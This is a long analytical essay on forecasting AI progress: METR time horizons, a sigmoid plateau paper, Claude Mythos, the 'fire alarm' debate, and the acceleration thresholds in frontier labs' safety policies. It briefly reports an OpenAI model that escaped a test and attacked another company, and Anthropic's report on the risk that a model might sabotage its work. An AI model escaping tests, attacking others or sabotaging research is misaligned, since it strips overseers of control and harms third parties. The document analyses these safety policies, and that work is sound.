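The reports may still have been right about pre-training. Greenblatt noted that by August 2025 companies had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and that none had produced a very large jump. The commentators were wrong to treat pre-training as a measure of all progress, just as companies were getting large gains from reinforcement learning.

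### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Within a week, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better than this. METR's measurements were less dramatic. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected them on the LessWrong forum:

| Model | Release | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
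|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | below the record of 20 min, or equal to it |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |

These figures can support a claim of steady progress, acceleration or slowdown, depending on which models and success rate are used. At 50% success, the rise from o3 to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of 197 days, close to the historical average of about 210, while the rise from Grok 4 to GPT-5 implies 92 days. At 80% success, the rise from o3 to GPT-5 implies 351 days, which would be a marked slowdown.

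A single disappointing model is weak evidence of a slowdown. Suppose half of new models fall below the trend line when progress is steady, and 90% do when its pace has halved. One model below the line then multiplies the odds of a slowdown by 1.8, which would raise someone's confidence from 10% to 17%.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released less than four months later, set the next record with a horizon of about five hours. The broad suggestion of a plateau was wrong, at least on this measure.

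A narrower claim from the same week held up. The AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of very rapid progress, implied a horizon of about four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. A commenter called β-redex, replying to tdo, doubted that any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon. None came close, and even Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached only about an hour. Another commenter pointed out that the best score on a coding benchmark was about 75%, while the scenario required 85% by the end of August. Both claims were easy to check because they compared a result with a number published earlier. They showed that one very fast forecast was failing, which is compatible with steady or even accelerating progress.

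### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster at first, then slows down and levels off. The point where it stops getting steeper is its inflection point. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that such a curve fits METR's time horizons at least as well as endless exponential growth. They used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

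$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $h$ is a model's horizon, $d$ is its release date, and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, so this fit also implies a ceiling on time horizons. The horizons of o3 and Grok 4, released on either side of the inflection date, suggest a halfway point of roughly 100 minutes, and so a ceiling of a little over three hours. METR had already estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours, but the interval began at 170 minutes, so it did not rule out that ceiling. METR added Opus 4.6 to its results on 20 February, 11 days after the date on the paper, and that model's entire 95% interval was above five hours.

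Ge and colleagues also fitted a more detailed model, in which a horizon is the product of two abilities:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\, k\bigr)$$

Here $b$ is the ability of the base model, $r$ is the ability added by reasoning training, and $k$ is 1 for reasoning models and 0 for others. If both $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids, the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The fitted curve stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

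This model is based on the idea that one technology can take over when another's gains run out. Ge and colleagues proved a general version for a product of $k$ evenly spaced sigmoids. The product's growth rate starts at $k$ and drops by about one each time a component passes its inflection point, until growth stops. On this view, scaling up base models drove progress until it became too expensive, and reasoning then kept progress going. Ge and colleagues write that "unless significant breakthroughs happen, progress will plateau."

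They compared five curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the fitted and measured horizons.

| Curve | Quantity optimized in the fit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| single sigmoid | squared error in the horizon | 27 |
| two abilities, both sigmoids | probability of the task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 |
| two abilities, both flexible curves | probability of the task results | 512 |
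| two abilities, both exponentials | probability of the task results | 2,875 |

The table is poor evidence for a sigmoid because only the single sigmoid was fitted to the quantity used for scoring. The effect is large in the last row, where the two-exponential model has eight times the error of METR's curve, even though it becomes a single exponential when $\gamma_2$ is close to zero and so could have matched that curve almost exactly. Squared error in minutes also gives the longest horizons nearly all the weight, so a handful of models from 2025 determine the shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, that their models had more parameters, and that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

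METR rejects sigmoids for a related reason. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so if growth hasn't visibly slowed, small changes in the data can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

The projected plateau had not appeared by November 2026. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, it would have been nearly seven hours in early July 2026, about where the two-ability model levels off. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found in its November update that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to account for the difference between seven hours and a working week.

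Ge and colleagues never defined a breakthrough, so they could explain away almost any result that contradicts their model by saying one must have happened. However, they offered the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth rather than as a firm forecast, and they called for using later data to choose between the curves.

*METR Time Horizons*, another forecast from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow without hitting a ceiling, with doubling times starting to lengthen in 2026 and returning to seven months in 2027. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is too close to the post's starting figure of 3.5 months to count as the predicted slowdown. Nobody can judge the 2027 prediction until that year ends. Commenters on the post noticed that horizons at 80% success had already returned to their older, slower trend after o3. That curve gave better grounds for announcing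 a slowdown than the 50% curve did.

### Todd's four explanations for Claude Mythos

Calls about a speed-up had the opposite problem in spring 2026, when one model, Claude Mythos Preview, stood out above the trend on Anthropic's index. Todd considered four explanations for its high score.

The score could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging behind. Anthropic could also have used an unusually large amount of computing power, bringing forward later gains. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was much larger. Another possibility was that AI was acquiring general skills in planning and correcting errors. A model that can manage a task lasting several weeks might then need little more to manage one lasting several months, and the length of tasks that models could manage would grow faster than exponentially.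 AI could also have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

The first two explanations predict a return to the old slope, and the other two predict that the speed-up will last. A single score can't show which pair is right, but Todd had another argument against the fourth explanation. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive. Todd preferred Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times, partly because an earlier METR study had found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Research also needs computing power, so Todd reckoned that 1.6 times the productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

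Those two figures imply that overall progress rises roughly as productivity to the power 0.39. Quadrupling productivity would then make progress 1.7 times as fast, and tripling the pace would require multiplying productivity by about 17. The models that helped build Mythos were weaker than Mythos, so AI assistance was unlikely to explain the jump. This doesn't rule out a speed-up among later models, which Anthropic's researchers could build with Mythos's help.

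### Five indicators and what followed

Todd named five things to watch over the next three months.

| Indicator | Position in spring 2026 | What would suggest a lasting speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos's time horizon at 80% success | unmeasured, with an estimate of about six hours | six hours or more |
| the next one or two big releases on the capabilities index | Mythos roughly on trend by outside estimates | scores above trend |
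| Anthropic's revenue | growing about tenfold a year, against three to four times at OpenAI | growth stays near tenfold |
| AI's effect on researchers' productivity | estimates from 1.6 to 4 times | better evidence for a large effect |
| price of computing power | up 30% in four months, after years of falling about 30% a year | prices keep rising |

Todd gave a specific number to check against the next results only for the horizon, and gave no rule for combining the five. METR published a result for an early version of Mythos on 8 May. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives a secondhand figure of just over three hours at 80% success, about half of Todd's estimate.

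Three hours still points to fast progress. The record at 80% success took almost ten months to triple from o3's 20 minutes to Opus 4.6's one hour, and Mythos apparently tripled it again in two months. The comparison is rough because the older figures come from a different set of tasks, but it shows that a result could miss the number Todd was watching for and still be well above the trend.

Later releases showed little sign of a new break on Epoch AI's index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Gemini 3 Pro had scored around 155 in November 2025. At the existing pace of 15.5 points a year, the record would have reached 166 in about August 2026, so Astra's score is close to the trend for the second half of that year.

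The answer also depends on the skill. Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software index, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. Todd had suspected that Epoch AI's index depended more on mathematics at the top end and Anthropic's more on long coding tasks. He considered coding more relevant to AI that speeds up its own development.

Anthropic's index points to a speed-up, but mainly because it includes models the company had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single step at Mythos with no change of slope, but argues that the internal models rule this out. The index was also changing. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations to score Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches, and that the older models' values all shifted slightly.

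Better evidence about AI's effect on research came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Revenue and computing prices are weak tests whichever way they move, because Anthropic can grow by taking customers from OpenAI, and a chip shortage can raise prices while models improve at the same rate as before.

Todd concluded in the spring that it was too early to tell, which was reasonable given only one high score. If the pace had already changed by then, this caution delayed the call by about six months. The November estimate came well after Todd's three-month window had closed, and it relied on internal data that no outside forecaster could have tracked.

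### Forecasters who expected a small speed-up

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected progress in 2026 to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Todd's forecast of 1.2 falls in the same range, but it isn't independent because it relied partly on Greenblatt's estimate of productivity. If METR's central estimate is right, all of these forecasts were too low, although the bottom of METR's range is 1.3, the same as the top of Greenblatt's.

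Some forecasters changed their minds quickly. A week after METR's assessment, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realized. He changed his view only moderately on whether AI research would keep accelerating once AI had fully automated it, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

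Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 is easier to score because it came with a range showing how uncertain it was, from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 at the 80th. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra went higher in case the faster recent pace continued. Models reached about 40 hours in November. One result in five should land above a good forecaster's 80th percentile, so the median was low but the range was not unreasonable.

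### Thin data, wrong measures and missing rules

The next table lists the main weakness of each call.

| Call | Test stated beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022 | none | no rule for deciding whether progress had hit a wall |
| slowdown reports, November 2024 | none | treated pre-training as a measure of all progress |
| plateau after GPT-5, August 2025 | none | relied heavily on one model |
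| sigmoid paper, February 2026 | plateau after about July 2026 | few models, and an undefined exception for breakthroughs |
| Todd, spring 2026 | five indicators, no combined rule | too few results to make a call |
| small speed-up in 2026 | a numerical range in Greenblatt's case | shared assumptions about AI's effect on research |

Both sides had little data to work with. Results on the longest tasks would best distinguish a plateau from a speed-up, but those tasks are the least well measured. In its January 2026 update, METR had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

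Some critics think the time horizon is the wrong measure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR paid its human testers by the hour, had about three successful attempts per task, and recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. When METR tried tasks from its own software, the engineers who maintained it finished 5 to 18 times as fast as the testers. On the messier half of the original tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time.

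Such errors affect the doubling time only if they vary with task length. Witkin argues that they do, because experts might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, so the true doubling time could be longer. This objection is plausible, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar bias. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph can't be saved. The bias could explain a speedup in 2024 only if it also grew around that time, and Epoch AI's index shows a similar change without using human times.

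The objection is stronger when the announcement concerns real work. Naam estimated from benchmark scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index. Someone who said in 2025 that AI was not yet ready to replace office workers could therefore have been right, but would have been wrong to infer that the models had stopped improving.

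### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Even a correct announcement may fail to persuade people. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no signal would make alarm about advanced AI commonly accepted before such AI arrived. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it.

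Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is not only evidence of a fire but also lets people leave without looking foolish, because they know everyone else has heard it too. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but no such alarm, because people could always dispute what each new result meant. He also doubted that experts would see a breakthrough coming, even shortly before it happened. Wilbur Wright, for example, told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another 50 years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

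At a conference in 2017, Yudkowsky asked a panel of experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. The panel had sounded sure that human-level AI was decades away, but after a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. Answering the question requires giving a result and a date that would prove the speaker wrong, which most of the slowdown calls did not do.

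Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky described, since people often ignore them or look to see what others are doing. Grace also argued that people respond to many serious risks without a single decisive signal, as evidence builds up and concern becomes more respectable. On this view, weaker signals can each partly serve as an alarm, and people can make it easier for one another to voice concern without waiting for a decisive one.

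The disagreement is partly about how much agreement is needed. Yudkowsky seems right that people would still be able to dispute the evidence. METR's November assessment persuaded several forecasters, but Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence, and within weeks Naam was using data from other companies to argue that such projections were badly wrong. Still, Davidson and others publicly changed their views, which fits Grace's account of gradual movement better than the idea that the only options are silence and general alarm.

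A stopping rule could serve as one of Grace's weaker signals. If people agree on the measure and the cut-off before the results arrive, they have less room to reinterpret the results afterwards, and nobody has to be the first to look alarmed. The rule would not bind anyone who had rejected the measure from the start, as Witkin did with METR's graph.

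## How AI companies define faster progress in their safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each made a speed-up in AI progress a threshold in their safety policies. A company that decides it has crossed the threshold must adopt stronger safeguards, so each threshold works as a stopping rule. Applying the rule requires knowing what to measure, which baseline to use, how long the faster pace must last and how many false alarms are tolerable. None of the three policies gives a false-alarm rate, and they vary widely in how precisely they specify the other three.

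### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research.

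For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a pace $r$ that is at least double both of two baselines:

$$r \ge 2\,\max(r_{\text{expected}},\; r_{\text{fastest}})$$

Here $r_{\text{expected}}$ is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and $r_{\text{fastest}}$ is the fastest pace it has seen over an extended period without such help.

Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one, so it can announce a crossing based on a forecast, before the pace changes. Its November 2026 announcement relied on a forecast. The policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be or how far ahead it may look, so expecting a doubling could mean seeing a 55% chance of one within two years or a 95% chance of one next quarter.

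Nobody can observe the first baseline, the pace expected without AI, because AI already helps with the research. It was the only baseline until July, when Anthropic added the second after discussing what to do if AI assistance merely kept progress from slowing. Suppose an index has always risen 15 points a year. Without AI it would now rise by only 7, because the easy gains have run out, but AI tools keep it at 15. The old wording would count this as crossing the threshold because the actual pace is more than double the expected one, but the new wording doesn't because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic made the change because the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and a steady pace may simply continue.

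That reason is sensible, and the second baseline is easier to check against past scores. But it also raises the threshold by more than it appears to, because the fastest of several noisy stretches tends to be fast partly by luck. "Extended" means over at least three model generations. In the running example, suppose a new generation arrives each quarter and the company divides nine quarters of history into three stretches. If the true pace was always 15 points a year, the fastest stretch would on average show a pace of about 21. Doubling that requires 42 points a year, or 2.8 times the true baseline.

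The policy requires at least three generations for the baseline but sets no minimum for the faster pace, so one exceptional model could in principle be enough.

Anthropic must also find it plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, and not to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Version 3.2, from April, required only that it "could" do so. The policy doesn't specify what probability counts as plausible or likely.

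### Why double nine-fold is 81-fold

The policy does not specify an index of capability, but its example uses effective scale-up, which combines growth in computing power with gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale-up is $3 \times 3 = 9$. Two years at that pace give $9 \times 9 = 81$, so doubling the pace means achieving an 81-fold gain in one year.

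An 18-fold gain may look like a doubling, but progress of this kind multiplies, so the comparison has to use logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 18}{\ln 9} \approx 1.3, \qquad \frac{\ln 81}{\ln 9} = 2$$

In this example, if computing power still only triples, automated research would have to help make algorithms 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress. A company could also reach 81 by multiplying its computing power by 27, but that speed-up would fail the test of cause.

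Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. The two figures Todd used for Claude Mythos Preview imply that productivity would have to rise about sixfold to double the rate of progress. A survey of how much faster employees feel they work therefore can't establish whether the company has crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

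OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it meets either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is that the model is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is that the model lets OpenAI produce a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. In a May announcement, OpenAI (2026) said this framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

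Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets separate levels for a model's ability and the pace of AI progress. A model reaches the automation level if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if Google's use of it to speed up AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

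| | Anthropic | OpenAI, Critical level | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | aggregate AI capabilities, with no index named | time needed for a generational improvement | AI progress, with no index named |
| Speed-up | 2 times | 5 times | "substantially" |
| Baseline | the higher of the expected pace and the fastest extended pace, both without significant AI help | 2024 | historical rates |
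| Duration | none stated | several months | none stated |
| Forecasts count | yes | not for the pace itself | no |
| Tolerated false-alarm rate | none stated | none stated | none stated |

OpenAI's rule is the most specific, but a "generational improvement" has no fixed size, so a company that releases models more often can call smaller steps generations. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough that two careful people could look at the same graph and disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

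The consequences of meeting these definitions also differ. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for the model. If Anthropic heavily redacts the public version of a risk report on such a model, it must get an outside review of the report. It also has separate plans for better security and monitoring. A false alarm would therefore disrupt OpenAI the most, which is a reason for it to demand stronger evidence.

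None of the companies decides by formula alone. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests beforehand, but the final decision also reflects "holistic judgment". For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested whether the model could find 41 real bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold for High. With so few bugs, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 88%. The test also measures only one research skill, and nobody has established how a given score translates into faster progress.

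*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines a superhuman research scientist, although models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks. It adds that in the report on GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators. A review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes that company's reliance on internal judgment. But Google DeepMind doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress is a good guide to what its models can contribute.

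### A proposed common threshold

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a minimum test that all three companies could accept and outsiders could check. The test has three steps: measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and determine whether a new model breaks it. For the first step, the paper recommends the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR's time-horizon measure had too few tasks left that the best models couldn't complete.

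If $C_n$ is the score of a company's latest record-setting model and $t_n$ is its release date, the rate of improvement since an earlier model, $k$ records back, is

$$r_{n,k} = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}}$$

The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the baseline $r_0$ and the two releases are at least three months apart. Because $k$ can exceed 1, a company can't avoid the test by releasing models every few weeks.

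The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. Otherwise it rises as progress speeds up. Suppose progress speeds up by 50% every year. After four years it is about five times as fast as at the start, but still only 1.5 times as fast as the year before. Anthropic's second baseline is safer than a rolling one because it excludes periods when AI contributed significantly to the research. But the policy doesn't specify when AI's contribution became significant, and choosing a later date would include faster progress in the baseline.

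Anterola and colleagues chose five times the baseline for three months because they read OpenAI's "several months" as three. They argue that this matches Anthropic's doubling if a doubling has to last a year. At $m$ times the baseline for $T$ years, the extra progress is

$$(m-1)\,T\,r_0$$

Both $(5-1)\times 0.25$ and $(2-1)\times 1$ equal one extra year of baseline progress, but the two rules can give different results. If the pace doubled and stayed there for a decade, Anthropic's rule could apply from the start, while the common rule would never apply except through noise.

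The researchers tested their rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read from a graph in Anthropic's report on the model. Mythos scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, which is a gain of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, the slope from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. Mythos's rate was 2.66 times the baseline, so it didn't cross the proposed threshold. The rate was 3.29 times the baseline when measured from Opus 4.6, which was released 61 days before Mythos.

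Both ratios exceed two, so on speed alone Mythos would have met a doubling rule. But the calculation depends on only four scores. If each had a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval for the ratio of 2.66 would run from about 1.6 to 4.5, which would rule out a fivefold speed-up but leave a doubling uncertain.

The proposal gives no error rate either, but one can be roughly estimated from the running example. A quarter at five times the baseline would be a five-sigma event there, so the rule would almost never raise a false alarm. But if the pace had doubled, the rule would signal in only about one quarter in 11,000. A rule that accepted a doubling over a single quarter would raise too many false alarms, with an 11% chance of one each quarter and a 59% chance of at least one over two years.

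The common rule therefore works for detecting the extreme speed-up in OpenAI's policy but not the smaller one in Anthropic's. To detect the smaller speed-up, an evaluator would have to accumulate evidence over several models, as CUSUM does.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. The test measures past progress, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. A company can delay a release to lower its measured rate, so an auditor might need to see scores for internal models. The formula also doesn't distinguish between causes of a speed-up. The researchers suggest looking for a matching change in computing power, but argue that faster progress could justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because other risks from AI would also arrive sooner.

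### Acting because a threshold can't be ruled out

Anthropic's October 2024 policy reversed the burden of proof by requiring an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Previously, the company had needed evidence that a model had crossed one. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious.

The new standard affected Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. It hadn't determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, so it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters for dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model.

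The usual rule is to act when the probability of a crossing is high enough, while the reversed rule is to act unless that probability is low enough. In the running example, a forecaster who had to act unless the probability of a doubled pace was below 10% would act in quarter 2, three quarters before one who waited for 90%. But if nothing had changed, the forecaster using the reversed rule would have an 11% chance of acting in the first quarter alone.

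Requiring a company to show that it has not crossed a threshold suits protections that it can put in place cheaply and relax later. It also gives the company a reason to improve its tests. Under the usual burden of proof, a company with poor tests can keep saying it has no evidence that it crossed the threshold.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a precautionary call was correct. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still found the weapons threshold too vague in April 2026 to be confident whether a model passed it. They also describe a trial of expert-level biology in which Opus 4.5 improved people's results by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 set beforehand. Anthropic gave no confidence interval, and the gap is too small to rule out that the true factor crossed the threshold.

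OpenAI provides a clearer case. In July 2026, after one of its models had escaped a test and attacked another company, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if this didn't count as a Critical cyber capability, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a different model, Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. By 3 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, so acting before the capability was confirmed had brought its response forward by up to four weeks.

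Anthropic had trouble applying the same standard to AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 didn't cross its threshold for automating entry-level research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, and version 3.4 counts the acceleration threshold as met only "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds. The policy therefore again requires Anthropic to show that the threshold has been crossed, rather than to rule it out, although this is easier to show because the policy accepts expectations and plausible causes.

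### The panel that was to verify AGI

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, so neither could credibly decide alone. With a safety threshold, a company has the opposite incentive, because announcing that it has crossed the threshold brings new duties.

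The panel could reject a declaration but not make one, so it protected against false alarms but not against late declarations. The companies also didn't announce who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would need.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, with a cap on the total. A verified declaration of AGI would no longer end the payments, so the verification panel has lost its main financial purpose.

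### Changing the threshold on the way to it

Critics accuse AI companies of rewriting thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic's changes are the best documented because the company publishes a list of them with reasons.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help leads to further tests, and no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | the level first considered would not need ASL-3 protections |
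| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | the main threats don't depend on employees stealing the model |
| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to keep risk acceptable whatever its rivals do | if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace |
| May 2026 | new wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | it follows the threat of concern more closely |
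| July 2026 | second baseline for faster progress | AI that only offsets a slowdown should not count |

The May 2025 change drew criticism because Anthropic made it eight days before activating ASL-3. Greenblatt objected that a company shouldn't weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic's explanation may be right, since a few dishonest employees pose a different risk from thousands of users. But it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no model was close to needing the protection.

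The May 2026 revision is harder to defend procedurally, because the old rule had arguably already been triggered when Anthropic replaced it. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company conceded that on a literal reading of the rule, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. Anthropic thought that reading was a poor match for the risk it had in mind and expected to revise the text. The new test is whether a model can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which describes the danger more exactly.

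The changes to the acceleration threshold are less suspicious. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress itself. The July revision made the threshold harder to cross as evidence of a speed-up was building. But four months later Anthropic announced that it had met the stricter threshold, so the revision may have delayed the announcement but didn't prevent it.

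OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also kept the option to change their rules. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. It may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it acknowledges the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its main ones, and may move an alert threshold if a model reaches it but still seems far from the main threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) said it made an earlier revision to help identify the threats that need the strictest oversight.

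These companies could hardly have written final definitions in 2023, when nobody had measured most of the abilities concerned. Keeping a bad threshold would produce false alarms or miss the real danger. But if a company can change what counts as crossing a threshold after seeing the results, its rule has no meaningful false-alarm rate and no limit on how long the company can take to announce a real change.

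A company could keep most of the flexibility by applying new wording only to later models and judging current models by both versions. Outsiders can already make some of these comparisons for Anthropic, which publishes marked-up copies of many revisions. The July change matters most here, because a company whose AI tools were only preventing a slowdown could have crossed the old threshold without coming near the new one.

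## Anthropic's 2026 decision that its threshold was met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A prospectus is the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Over the previous seven months, Anthropic had compared its recent pace of progress with its earlier pace several times, including more models each time.

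| Date in 2026 | Document | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview | slope ratio from 1.86 to 4.3, threshold not met |
| August | Anthropic's risk report on its models as of 15 July | speed-up of less than 2, threshold not met |
| 2 November | first amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic might meet the threshold imminently |
| 5 November | METR's two reports | slope ratio of 1.9, threshold plausibly met by 15 July |
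| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model doesn't meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | second amendment to the prospectus | threshold met |

A system card is the report a company publishes on a new model's abilities and risks.

### The first slope ratios

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with its conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which reveal a change early.

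By then Anthropic had started to measure the pace directly. For the Mythos Preview card in April, it calculated AECI scores from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then kept only its own record-setting models and fitted a line with one bend, trying the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope after the bend was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where the bend was placed.

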